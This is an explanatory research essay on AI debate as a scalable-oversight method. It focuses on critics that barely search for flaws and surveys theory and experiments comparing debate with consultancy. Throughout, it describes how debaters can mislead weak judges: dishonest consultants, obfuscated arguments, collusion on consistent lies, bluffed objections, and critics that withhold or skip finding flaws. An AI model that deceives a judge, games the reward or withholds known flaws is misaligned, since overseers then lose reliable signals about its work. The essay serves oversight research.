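# Lazy critics in AI debate: what remains of debate's advantage when the critic barely looks for flaws

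## What the critic is for, and what it would mean for debate to collapse

AI debate is a way to supervise an AI system that outperforms whoever has to check its work. Two models argue about an answer, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, decides from their arguments whether the answer is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018. It is part of scalable oversight, the study of how to keep training signals accurate when a model knows more than the people rating it.

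Developers tune language models largely on human ratings of their answers, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, RLHF trains models to sound truthful whether or not they are. They argue for adding an opponent because neither side can then get away with a claim that the other can refute in the judge's eyes. This works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, rely on a similar asymmetry, that verifying a bug in a program is easier than finding one. The critic therefore looks for flaws and the judge verifies them, an arrangement that depends on the critic actually looking.

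### A round on a short program

In proposer-critic debate, the proposer answers a question, the critic responds to it, and the judge rules on the proposer's answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) ran this format on programming problems and grid puzzles in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, and one of their programming rounds shows what a critic can add.

The task was to construct a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total *s*. (A node's subtree is the node itself plus everything below it.) Some totals are impossible, and the program must reject them. The proposer's program rejected a total only when *s* was smaller than *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. This minimum occurs when all the other nodes hang directly from the root, so that the root's subtree has size *n* and each of the *n* − 1 leaves has a subtree of size 1. With three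 nodes the minimum is 5, yet the program's check accepts 3 and 4. The program failed six of its ten hidden tests.

A weaker model, judging from the problem and the program alone, called the program correct. It traced the three sample inputs from the problem statement and a trivial case with two nodes, and found no errors because none of those inputs triggered the bug. In the debate, the critic used the flat tree to argue that the check was too weak. The judge worked out the bound itself, then tried an input that neither debater had run, three nodes with a requested total of 3. The sizes added up to 5, so the judge ruled the program incorrect.

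The critic showed the judge where to look. The judge had not thought to look there, but could do the rest itself. If the critic had instead run the three samples, seen them pass and agreed with the proposer, the judge would have had the same program and a second opinion in its favour. That might leave the judge where it would have been with no critic, or the endorsement might make it less likely to check anything, in which case the critic would have done harm. No published experiment appears to have tested this with a deliberately lazy critic, so the evidence has to come from theory and from experiments designed for other purposes.

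### Debates, consultancies and bare answers

Those experiments use several formats, and the format affects what a lazy critic can do. Much of the earlier work used two-sided debate, in which two debaters argue for opposing answers, usually assigned by the experimenter. Michael and colleagues ran it with people, many from New York University's debate team, who argued about short stories that the judge could not read. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran it with language models on nine question-answering tasks. They also tried a variant called open debate, in which one debater argues for the answer it would choose itself and the other has to oppose it.

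Elasky and colleagues go further and let the critic agree. In an earlier write-up, Elasky and Nakasako explain that they chose this because developers do not want to train models to argue deliberately for wrong positions. That seems a fair worry, but a critic that may agree can do nothing and still look reasonable, whereas one told to object has to produce at least a stock objection. A commenter on the team's later post, *When does debate help a weak judge* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), complained that the format was less an adversarial debate than "a scaffolded grader", and the team conceded that it was not adversarial.

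Three formats have one speaker or none. In answer-only judging, the judge sees only the task and the proposed answer. In open consultancy, the proposer also defends the answer it chose, but there is still no critic. The name comes from Fabien Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024), which defends letting even untrusted models pick their side, provided that they are trained to be as convincing as possible. In assigned consultancy, a single adviser has to defend an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time.

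Michael and colleagues designed assigned consultancy as a deliberately dishonest worst case of RLHF, which makes it easy for debate to beat. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the consultancy baseline in their own results is probably weak, because the consultant must argue for the wrong answer half the time. We learn little about the critic when debate beats this baseline, because the comparison both removes the critic and forces the consultant to argue for wrong answers. Open consultancy and answer-only judging remove the critic without changing the proposer's answer.

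(Many papers also report direct question-answering, where the judge model attempts the task itself without a proposer. That measures how hard the task is for the judge, which is a different matter.)

### What counts as the proposer alone

If we say that debate "collapses to proposer-alone performance" when the critic is lazy, we need to specify which performance we mean, because the literature contains at least three candidates.

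One baseline is the judge's accuracy from the answer alone, which is the natural comparison for testing whether the critic's message was worth reading. Another is the judge's accuracy after a one-sided defence. This is the right comparison for a full debate, where the proposer also argues its case. The two baselines can differ a good deal, because a defence may explain a correct answer that the judge would otherwise have misunderstood, or persuade the judge to accept a wrong one. Kenton and colleagues found that judges in open consultancy were as convinced when the consultant had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one.

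The remaining candidate concerns the proposer's answers rather than the judge's verdicts. It is the share of answers that are correct when a developer trains or selects a proposer to win the judge's approval. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* measures this without any training. For each question, the team samples 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, has a weak judge score every pair, and calculates which solutions a proposer would submit if it kept the best-scoring of *n* samples. Proposer-alone performance means the same procedure with no critic, so the proposer optimises directly against the judge. On a set of programming problems, the proposer without a critic won more often but was right less often as optimisation increased.

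*Research update*, a post on reinforcement learning in debate games, gives a practical reason to care about this measure. It treats the quality of proposals as a core sign of success because it expects a deployed model to answer without a debate afterwards. On that view, debate is a way to train the model, and the judge's verdicts matter for what the model learns from them.

An experiment can show collapse on one of these measures and not on another, because judge accuracy depends on every verdict while selection depends mostly on the order of the top-scoring programs. Suppose a judge scores twenty programs for the same problem, ten right and ten wrong, and one of the wrong programs gets the highest score. A critic that exposes only that program changes one verdict in twenty. The judge's accuracy rises by five points, which a small study would miss, but selection now picks a correct program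 instead of a wrong one. A lazy critic that attaches the same vague doubts to every program may instead lower all the scores by about the same amount. Accuracy then falls because some correct programs drop below the judge's threshold, but the ranking doesn't change, so selection picks the same program as before.

### Lazy, outmatched or withholding

Here, a lazy critic is one that could find the flaw but does little or no searching for it. An outmatched critic searches but isn't able to find the flaw. A withholding critic finds the flaw but doesn't report it. In the tree problem, all three could have written the same paragraph, saying that the samples pass, the logic looks sound, and they agree.

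The tone of a critique also does not reveal how much work went into it. Elasky and colleagues present a case in which the proposer gave a wrong answer to an olympiad-style problem about sharing out candy, and the critic endorsed it, citing verified arithmetic and an "exhaustive check". Across their five pairings of models, critics endorsed a wrong answer in 7% to 20% of all rounds. Those rates do not show whether the critics failed to look for flaws or looked and missed them.

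With people, too, it is hard to tell whether a debater was outmatched or didn't look hard enough. Michael and colleagues found that in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. They expect more skilled debaters to make fewer such mistakes, which in effect treats these debaters as outmatched. But the debaters had the whole story in front of them, and another half-hour of rereading might have helped as much as another year of practice.

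There is some evidence that models can spot flaws without stating them, even though withholding sounds like the most unusual of the three cases. Saunders and colleagues trained the same model to give a yes-or-no judgement on whether an answer contains a flaw and to write a critique naming one. They then had the model choose the better of two answers, either by its yes-or-no score or by how severe a flaw its critiques identified, with human labellers assessing the critiques. On summaries of stories and articles, the yes-or-no score picked better answers, and the difference did not shrink as models grew. The same held on a logic task where the model has to satisfy a set of clauses. Critiques did better on six-digit addition and a reading-comprehension test.

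This result shows that a model's critiques do not always include the information it can use to sort answers, so a critic that reports no flaw may still have information about the answer's quality. The result is not good evidence that the model is concealing flaws. For the summaries, the paper suggests that the model may recognise a labeller's writing style and guess that this labeller makes more mistakes, without having any particular mistake to report.

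If two transcripts are the same, whether the critic was lazy or outmatched doesn't affect the judge's verdict in that round, since the judge has only the text to go on. The cause matters over many rounds, because the two critics miss different things. An outmatched critic catches the easy bugs and misses the hard ones, while a lazy critic can miss both, including bugs the judge could have confirmed in a moment, which are where a critic is most useful. An experiment that swaps in a smaller critic is therefore indirect evidence about laziness, whatever its result. The remedies also differ, since more capability helps an outmatched critic but may do nothing for a lazy one.

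### Keeping score

Plain accuracy works well when half the answers are right, as in two-sided debates over a correct and an incorrect option. It works less well when the proposer is usually right, because a judge can then score highly by approving everything. Elasky and colleagues therefore report macro-F1. For each of the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect", one takes the precision (how often that verdict is right when the judge gives it) and the recall (how many of the answers deserving that verdict receive it). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

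F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two F1 scores.

If 70% of the answers in a set are correct and a judge always says "correct", the judge's accuracy is 0.70. For the verdict "correct", precision is 0.70 and recall is 1, so F1 is 1.4/1.7, or about 0.82. For "incorrect", recall is zero because the judge never gives that verdict, and F1 counts as zero. The average of the two F1 scores is about 0.41.

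The same commenter pointed out that macro-F1 can reward judges for spreading their verdicts more evenly, even if they can't tell correct answers from incorrect ones. On this set, a judge who tosses a coin scores about 0.48, which is higher than one who always says "correct". This could inflate debate's advantage, since a one-sided defence pushes judges towards approval. In reply, the team checked one of its programming pairings and found that random judges with the two formats' verdict balances would differ by only about 0.01. It also recalculated its results with Youden's J, which adds the share of correct answers the judge accepts to the share of incorrect ones it rejects and subtracts 1. Any judge who guesses at random gets zero on it, whatever the balance of verdicts, and the reported gains held up. A lazy-critic experiment would need the same check, because a critic that always agrees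 might push judges towards "correct" and lower macro-F1 without making them any worse at telling good answers from bad.

With a score chosen, the question of collapse comes down to a fraction, the retained share:

retained share = (lazy-critic score − baseline) / (full-critic score − baseline)

Suppose the judge scores 0.60 from the answer alone, 0.80 with a full critic and 0.65 with a lazy one. The full critic adds 0.20 and the lazy critic adds 0.05, so the retained share is 0.25. A share of 1 would mean the full critic's search for flaws added nothing. A share of 0 means debate's advantage has fully collapsed, and a negative share means the judge would do better with no critic than with the lazy one.

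The choice of baseline can change the answer entirely. If the judge in this example scores 0.70 after hearing the proposer's defence, the same lazy critic has a retained share of −0.5 against that baseline. Real baselines differ by this much, and in both directions. *When does debate help a weak judge* reports that a pair of Qwen models on mathematics problems had a macro-F1 of 0.64 from the answer alone and 0.54 after a defence, while a pair of Gemini models on grid puzzles went from 0.72 to 0.77.

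The fraction is also meaningful only if its denominator is clearly above zero. In one pairing on code, Elasky and colleagues measured a gain of 0.014 from full debate over open consultancy, with a confidence interval that included zero. Dividing by a gain that small and uncertain could produce almost any retained share.

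## Theory: when a critic has reason to search, and what its silence tells the judge

Theorists of debate mostly ask whether an honest player can win and how much computing it needs. Their proofs avoid the separate question of whether the player would make the effort, because the payoffs include no penalty for effort.

### Free effort in the original game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) define debate in *AI safety via debate* as a zero-sum game, in which each agent maximises its own chance of winning and one side's gain is the other's loss. They hope that at equilibrium, where neither agent can do better by changing its strategy alone, both tell the truth and try to uncover whatever the other missed. A critic in this game searches for flaws because finding them helps it win. But the theory gives the agents unlimited computing power and restricts only the judge, so the critic never needs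 to save computation by searching less.

Their example of counting primes shows how much work the critic can have to do. Alice states how many primes there are up to some large number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false too, and Bob, the critic, says which. She splits that half again, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can easily test. Bob's job is hard because he has to know which count is false at every split, and the best known method of counting primes takes about twice as long for every two bits added to the number. If he guessed instead, one wrong guess could leave him attacking a true claim.

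When effort carries no penalty for the critic, its silence is also informative. Irving and colleagues describe a game in which two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel to a judge who cannot see the photograph. If Alice lies about a pixel and Bob knows it, he can win by revealing that pixel, so Irving and colleagues take his failure to reveal it as an admission that she is right. This inference is sound only if Bob looked. In the researchers' own experiment, which used images of handwritten digits, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% on six random pixels to 88.9% on six pixels chosen in debate. But the experimenters supplied the effort by having the software simulate 10,000 continuations before every move for both players.

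### Flaws that nobody can find

Some searches fail however hard the critic tries. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, named this the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater gives a long argument that contains an error, and neither side can find the error.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with the product of two very large primes. Alice claims that this number is prime, divides the range below it into intervals, and claims that none of them contains a factor. A quick test shows Bob that a factor exists but not where it is, and finding it is so hard that a common form of encryption depends on the difficulty. Bob therefore knows that Alice is wrong but can't choose the right interval, and a judge who sees him fail can't tell how hard he tried.

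*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, avoids this problem by limiting the work that honesty requires, so that an honest debater can win within a fixed amount of computing time even against an opponent with no limit. However, the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that a human could judge. For a change to a large program, that would mean explaining how and why every piece of the code works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this written argument can be too long for an AI to produce even when its own reasoning is short.

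The time limit in this result caps how much computation a player can use, but doesn't penalize computation below the cap. Each player's payoff is its probability of winning, so two strategies that win equally often have the same payoff, even if one uses all the permitted time and the other almost none. The proof therefore shows that an honest player can do the work within the time limit, but assumes that it will.

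### Protocols that ask less of the critic

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the critic's task. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, whom they call the estimator, gives a probability for each one instead of choosing one to attack. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach something a human can judge. If Alice named the direction correctly, she earns more the further off Bob was.

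Suppose that one subclaim in ten is false and neither player can tell which. Under the older rules, Bob has to pick it out, and a random pick succeeds one time in ten. If Alice hides the flaw in the same way for three rounds, he catches her once in a thousand debates, far too rarely to train on. Under the new rules, Bob gives each subclaim a 10% chance of being false. Alice can't show that he is far off on any of them, so hiding the flaw gains her very little.

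Bob still has to work. The opening reward depends on how far he agrees with Alice's first claim, so if he lazily put a high probability on everything, a dishonest Alice would collect nearly all of it and could then decline to challenge him. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy of Alice's there is a Bob who limits what she can gain, using computing power comparable to hers. "Comparable" allows a large gap, because their bound on his work, though polynomial in the size of the problem, contains a factor of 2^(3k), where k is the number of subclaims per round. For ten subclaims that factor is about a billion, so they assume k stays small. The proof also doesn't provide a way to build this Bob, since each step of the construction needs the true answers.

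The guarantee requires stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims must not overturn the conclusion. (The July 2026 version corrects an error in an earlier preprint's definition of stability.) The protocol rejects a correct argument if Alice can only split it in an unstable way.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses the same condition to design a critic that needs no opinion about any subclaim. In the paper's example, Alice argues that most published papers support a modelling assumption, claiming that two-thirds do. If most papers don't support it, she must have mislabelled at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those she counted in favour. Bob picks a paper at random from those she counted in favour, so he then has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a mislabelled one. If she had claimed only 50 papers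 out of 99, a single mistake would reverse her conclusion, and Bob could win by showing that her argument was that fragile.

They generalise the "four" in this example to a quantity ρ, which measures how easily errors in the subclaims can overturn the conclusion. Over *d* levels of splitting, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64, so it takes about 190 runs to have a 95% chance of catching the claim. Honest play is also the best strategy for each side whatever the other does, which is a stronger guarantee than prover-estimator debate offers.

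This is the closest debate theory comes to a critic that can safely be a little lazy. The critic doesn't have to understand the papers, but it does have to sample them properly. If Bob always challenged the first paper on the list, Alice would put her errors in the others. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can use substantially fewer than ρ^*d* checks against human judgement if it can only query that judgement and cannot look inside it. Much of the effort has moved from Bob's reasoning to repeated runs, and this bound limits how far that effort can be reduced.

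Many of the tasks in debate experiments are also poorly suited to the method. A program is correct only if all its parts are, so if Alice splits it into parts, one bad part makes the whole claim false. In the tree problem, the fault was a single check on the requested total. If the program were split into a hundred parts, drawing one at random would find such a fault one time in a hundred.

### An objective that permits agreement

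Even when effort is free, a poorly chosen objective can leave the critic with no reason to look for flaws. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who have to learn the judge's standards from its verdicts. Suppose a developer wants the critic with the smallest worst-case losses. The worst case is a proposer that is always right and always defends itself irrefutably. Every critic loses every round against that proposer, so by this measure all critics are equally good, including one that always agrees.

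Lechner and colleagues construct an example in which this goes badly wrong. One question has two possible answers, and the proposer can support its answer with a strong or a weak argument. After the strong argument, the judge rules correctly whatever the critic replies, but after the weak one it adopts the critic's reply. The proposer starts with a random answer and a random argument and changes them only when it loses. A quarter of the time it starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument, and against an agreeable critic it then wins every round and never changes. Over 1,000 rounds, the proposer on average gives at least 250 wrong answers but loses at most 1.5 rounds, so its win rate alone would suggest that training had gone very well.

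The remedy in this example is to score the critic on regret, which counts only the losses it could have avoided. The critic then has to dispute any answer that it might overturn, and the average number of wrong answers falls to at most 1.5. But in another of their constructions, opponents that minimise their worst-case regret can still be wrong half the time, whereas cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. This isn't a reason to drop counterarguments, because a cooperative critic, as Lechner and colleagues define it, still offers them in good faith.

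Experimenters also make assumptions about effort, but they rarely state them. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. Its form of debate "assumes that both debaters will faithfully engage in an adversarial debate". The paper relates success in the game to the models' general ability and treats incentive problems as out of scope, so its model does not cover lazy critics.

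### When a search pays

A small model, with invented numbers, shows what changes once effort has a price. A search costs the critic *c*. The answer is wrong with probability *p*, a search finds an existing flaw with probability *d*, and the critic earns *R* when the judge sustains its objection. If the critic can win only by finding a flaw, it searches when

*p* · *d* · *R* > *c*

With *c* = 0.03, *d* = 0.6 and *R* = 1, the threshold is an error rate of 0.03/0.6, or 5%. Below that, the critic does better not to search, even though nearly one answer in twenty may be wrong. A more accurate proposer can therefore lead the critic to search less. Obfuscated arguments also discourage searching because they lower *d*. If a search found only 6% of flaws, the critic would have no reason to search until half of all answers were wrong.

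If a trained critic's reward depends only on the verdict, a long examination and a quick glance earn the same reward whenever they lead to the same verdict, so *c* is zero. A length penalty makes *c* positive by subtracting from the reward for each token the critic writes. A fixed token budget does so indirectly, because tokens the critic uses to test a program are no longer available for explaining what is wrong with it. The developer's computing bill affects *c* only if the developer includes it in the reward. Even when *c* is zero, a critic may learn to be lazy in training, because when errors are rare, searching changes its reward in only a few rounds.

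### Deterrence

The threshold treats the error rate as fixed, but in training the proposer can adapt to the critic. Game theorists call this an inspection game, like the one between a taxpayer and an auditor. Suppose the proposer loses 1 point whenever the critic catches an error. Careful work also lowers its payoff by 0.05 points and leaves 2% of its answers wrong, while careless work doesn't lower it and leaves 30% wrong.

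If the critic never searched, the proposer would always be careless. If the critic always searched, carelessness would add 0.28 × 0.6 = 0.168 caught errors per round, so the proposer would always take care. Only 2% of answers would then be wrong, which is below the critic's 5% threshold, so the critic would stop searching. Neither pattern is stable, so at equilibrium both sides randomise. The critic searches in 0.05/0.168, or about 30%, of rounds, which leaves the proposer indifferent between care and carelessness. The proposer is careless in about 11% of rounds, which keeps the error rate at the 5% threshold and leaves the critic indifferent between searching and not searching.

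This critic is idle in most rounds and catches only 18% of the flaws, but it cuts the error rate from 30% to 5% because the proposer never knows when the critic will look. Most of the critic's value is deterrence. An experiment that gives critics a fixed set of answers cannot measure deterrence, because the proposer has already finished its work.

Raising the proposer's penalty leaves the error rate at 5%, because the critic's own payoffs determine that rate. A higher penalty only lets the critic deter carelessness with fewer searches. To lower the error rate, the developer has to make searches easier, more effective or better rewarded, or require them. If the critic had to search in slightly more than 30% of rounds, the proposer would do best to take care every time, and errors would fall to 2%. The critic wouldn't search that often by choice, because each search would take 0.03 from its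 payoff and add only 0.012.

Real training may not settle at such an equilibrium. Irving and colleagues worry about a cycle in which both agents learn to be honest and forget how to point out flaws, after which an agent goes back to lying and wins for a while. In the inspection game, too, a critic that has stopped searching entirely looks harmless until the proposer adapts.

### What silence is worth

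The judge usually can't see whether the critic searched. Suppose that 70% of answers are correct, and the judge believes that the critic catches 60% of flaws and wrongly objects to 10% of correct answers. Out of 100 answers, the judge expects the critic to stay silent on 63 of the 70 correct ones and 12 of the 30 wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, silence should raise the judge's confidence that an answer is correct from 0.70 to 63/75, or 0.84.

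If the critic never looks for flaws and is silent on all 100 answers, the true figure is still 0.70. If it looks in three rounds out of ten and says nothing in the others, its silence carries a little information, and the true figure is about 0.73.

Whether the misplaced confidence does any harm depends on what else the judge knows. Suppose the judge also reads each answer itself and doubts half of the wrong answers and a tenth of the correct ones. If it rejects every answer it doubts, it is right 78% of the time, which is its baseline without a critic.

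A judge who recognises that the critique is empty will ignore it and stay at 78%. Debate then performs the same as the baseline, and the critic has only wasted some computing.

A judge who trusts the silence does worse. When the judge doubts an answer, the chance that the answer is correct is only 0.32, so on its own it would reject the answer. If it assumes that the silent critic searched diligently, its estimate rises to 0.51, just enough for it to accept. The judge now accepts every answer and is right 70% of the time. With a critic that did search, it would be right 81% of the time, if the judge and critic made their mistakes independently. In this example, the judge loses more accuracy by trusting a lazy critic than it would gain from a diligent one.

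The third possibility is a judge that checks every answer itself and counts only what it has verified. A lazy critic's silence doesn't affect this judge, even if the judge doesn't know the critic is lazy. But the judge also learns nothing from a diligent critic's silence, and if it could check everything thoroughly, it would hardly need a critic. An objection can still help the judge by showing it where to look, as one did in the tree problem.

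A small change in the numbers would remove the harm in the second case. If the judge's own reading had caught 55% of the wrong answers instead of 50%, the critic's silence would no longer have outweighed the judge's doubts, and the judge would have reached the same verdicts as without a critic. This assumes that the judge reads just as carefully when it has a critic to rely on, which real judges may not do.

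### Paying for opposition

A developer might try to avoid the problem by using one neutral investigator instead of two opponents. The economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole gave a reason against this in *Advocates* (1999). They consider a decision-maker who can't observe how hard anyone looked for evidence and can reward people only according to the decision. Evidence may exist for moving away from the status quo in either of two directions, and evidence for one direction cancels out evidence for the other.

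As an illustration, suppose that searching one side costs *K* and finds evidence 40% of the time. A neutral investigator receives a payment whenever the decision moves. If it searches one side, the decision moves 40% of the time. If it searches both, the decision moves only when exactly one search succeeds, which happens 48% of the time. The second search adds only eight percentage points because it often cancels the first. To make that search worthwhile, the payment has to be 12.5*K*, so the investigator's expected pay is 6*K* for work that costs 2*K*. Suppose instead that two advocates each receive a prize only when the decision goes their way. An advocate that searches wins 24% of the time, and one that doesn't never wins. A prize of about 4.2*K* is enough to make each one search, and their expected pay totals 2*K*.

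Part of this also applies to debate, where developers find it easier to reward verdicts than effort. Irving and colleagues give another reason to keep the players opposed. If the judge rewarded both players for seeming honest, the players could collude on a consistent set of lies.

In Dewatripont and Tirole's basic model, nobody can fabricate evidence, so an advocate that hasn't searched has nothing to show. A critic in a debate, however, can always write an objection. If the judge sustains empty objections with probability *b*, a critic can earn *bR* on average without looking at the answer. A critic that searches and finds nothing can still bluff, so searching adds only *p* · *d* · (1 − *b*) · *R*. With *b* at one half, the error rate at which searching becomes worthwhile doubles from 5% to 10%. Opposed rewards then encourage objections more than evidence. With the beliefs in the Bayes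 example, a critic that objected to everything would persuade a trusting judge to reject everything, and the judge would be right only 30% of the time.

The developer could fine the critic for objections that the judge rejects. If *b* is one half, a fine equal to the reward makes bluffing worthless and brings the threshold back to 5%. The fine also discourages the critic from reporting a real flaw that the judge seems unlikely to understand.

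The assumption about evidence holds best where the judge can easily verify an objection. An input that makes a program fail comes close to what Dewatripont and Tirole had in mind, because a critic can't make a working program fail by arguing well. But a critic can claim that any program's logic looks fragile. Dewatripont and Tirole's argument also applies less directly to the format Elasky and colleagues used, since a critic that is free to agree isn't necessarily an advocate for the other side.

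## Experiments that compare judges with and without a critic

### Debate against an adviser who often has to lie

The early experiments compared two-sided debate with assigned consultancy. Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people to debate and judge hard comprehension questions about science-fiction stories, each about 28,000 characters long and hidden from the judge. In each turn a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 of verbatim quotation. A lone consultant could write twice as much, so the judge could receive the same amount of text in either format. The judge decided when to stop, and each extra round slightly reduced the judge's score.

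In 154 debates between people, judges chose the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% in 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). When GPT-4 argued instead, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. GPT-4 was poor at defending wrong answers. Judges were right in 87% of the consultancies where it defended a wrong answer, but in only 74% of those where it defended the right one.

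People lied better. Human consultants who had to defend a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. About half the consultants were in that position, so an overall accuracy of 74% means that judges were right about 88% of the time when the consultant had the right answer, which is slightly better than in debate. Debate's ten-point gain therefore came from the rounds in which the experimenters made the consultant lie. If judges had responded in the same way to consultants who were right six times in seven, consultancy would have reached 84% too. (That figure is rough, because judges who know that a consultant is usually right will probably trust it more, even when it is wrong.)

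Khan, Hughes and colleagues, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), had models argue opposite sides of questions from the same collection of stories. With debate, model judges answered 76% of questions correctly and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without help. Judges were also more accurate with debate than with consultancy. As consultants became more persuasive, judges became less accurate, because this helped consultants arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for right ones.

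In this kind of task, though, a second debater may help without criticising anything. Kenton and colleagues note that the judges in Khan's experiments gained nothing from extra rounds, and did better with the quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. They suggest that exposing an opponent's mistakes may bring no advantage here. If so, a debater who quoted good lines for its own side and ignored the other side's case might help the judge almost as much as one who looked carefully for flaws in it.

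Kenton and colleagues kept three tasks with text hidden from the judge and added six in which the judge saw everything the debaters saw. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro to argue and tested four models as judges. Debate beat assigned consultancy on every task. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also reports that debate beat consultancy, both with human judges and with several kinds of model judge.

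Debate compared much less favourably with having the judge answer the question alone. On the text tasks where nothing was hidden, GPT-3.5 did better after a debate (p = 0.037) and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse after a debate, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged debates between copies of itself.

### Letting the adviser choose its side

Roger's open consultancy does not require the consultant to lie. Kenton and colleagues tested it using only those of their existing consultancies in which the model happened to be defending the answer it would have chosen. They selected open debates the same way. The model's choice was correct on 88% of the questions with hidden text, 84% of the text questions with nothing hidden, and 71% of the questions with images.

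Judges were less willing to accept the model's choice when the model had an opponent. Compared with open consultancy, they were much more accurate when the choice was wrong and slightly less accurate when it was right. Overall, the opponent did not make judges more accurate. On the hidden-text tasks, they were more accurate with open consultancy. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well in both formats, and the weaker judges did worse after a debate.

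These results are consistent with each other because the model was usually right. If 84% of its choices are correct, a loss of one point on the correct ones cancels a gain of five points on the wrong ones. An opponent who must object also argues for the wrong answer in 84% of rounds, so the judge learns nothing from the fact that it objects. Kenton and colleagues still see open debate as the more promising source of a training signal, because they think it matters most that a weak judge notices a stronger model's mistakes. They also suggested a version in which both debaters could choose their side, even the same one.

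### Five pairings with a critic free to agree

Elasky and colleagues tested something close to that version in May 2026. Their judges assessed proposed answers to 976 competitive-programming problems from CodeContests+, where a program counts as correct if it passes hidden tests, and to 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, the solver must infer a rule from a few example grids of coloured cells and produce one more grid exactly. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed answer, so the critic could not quote text from them that the judge hadn't seen.

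In each of the five pairings, a stronger model played both proposer and critic, and a weaker model from the same family judged. The gap in ability varied. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the puzzles on its own and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%, whereas in the larger Qwen pairing the stronger model solved 74% of the programming problems and the judge solved 65%. With a partial exception for Gemini's consultancies, the proposer's answer to each problem was the same in every format, so any difference in the verdicts came from the text added to that answer.

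*When does debate help a weak judge* gives the macro-F1 scores for all four formats:

| Debater and judge | Task | Answer only | Open consultancy | Answer and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
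| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

Full debate beat open consultancy by 14.0, 14.0 and 15.7 points on the first three pairings. The difference was +1.4 points on gpt-oss and −0.2 on the smaller Qwen pairing. Elasky and colleagues calculated confidence intervals with a paired bootstrap. They resampled the problems 10,000 times, allowing repeats, recalculated the difference between the two formats each time, and used the spread of the results as the interval. The intervals for the first three pairings exclude zero, but with only 120 puzzles they are wide (6 to 26 points for Opus).

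The other two results don't prove that debate had no effect. Elasky and colleagues calculate that their experiments had an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 3.3 points on gpt-oss and 4.6 points on the smaller Qwen pairing, and they conclude that the results rule out gains larger than about 3 to 5 points. The upper ends of the confidence intervals, 3.7 and 3.1 points, are roughly consistent with this.

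Where debate helped, it was mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. The share of rounds in which the judge accepted a wrong answer fell from 16.0% under open consultancy to 8.7% under debate with the larger Qwen models, from 18.3% to 8.3% with Gemini, and from 27.7% to 18.5% with Opus. The share in which the judge rejected a right answer changed by less than three percentage points for each.

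The Opus 4.5 results look quite different when the baseline is a judge that saw only the answer. That judge wrongly rejected the answer in 21.0% of rounds and wrongly accepted it in 16.0%. After the critic's opening, the figures were 0.8% and 19.2%, so the critic helped only by persuading the judge to accept right answers it had doubted. The proposer's own defence had nearly the same effect, cutting wrongful rejections to 2.5%, but it also raised wrongful acceptances to 27.7%. Compared with a judge that has heard that defence, the critic helps mainly by getting the judge to reject wrong answers.

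This matters for a lazy critic because it can agree with an answer without searching for flaws. A critic that endorsed everything might also have reassured Opus 4.5 about many right answers, but it could not have stopped the judge from accepting wrong ones.

### A critic worth listening to, and a judge who checks

Elasky and colleagues explain the split between the pairings by two conditions. The critic margin must be positive, meaning that the critic sorts right answers from wrong ones better than the judge does from the answer alone. The judge must also treat the critique as a claim to check rather than just summarise it as testimony.

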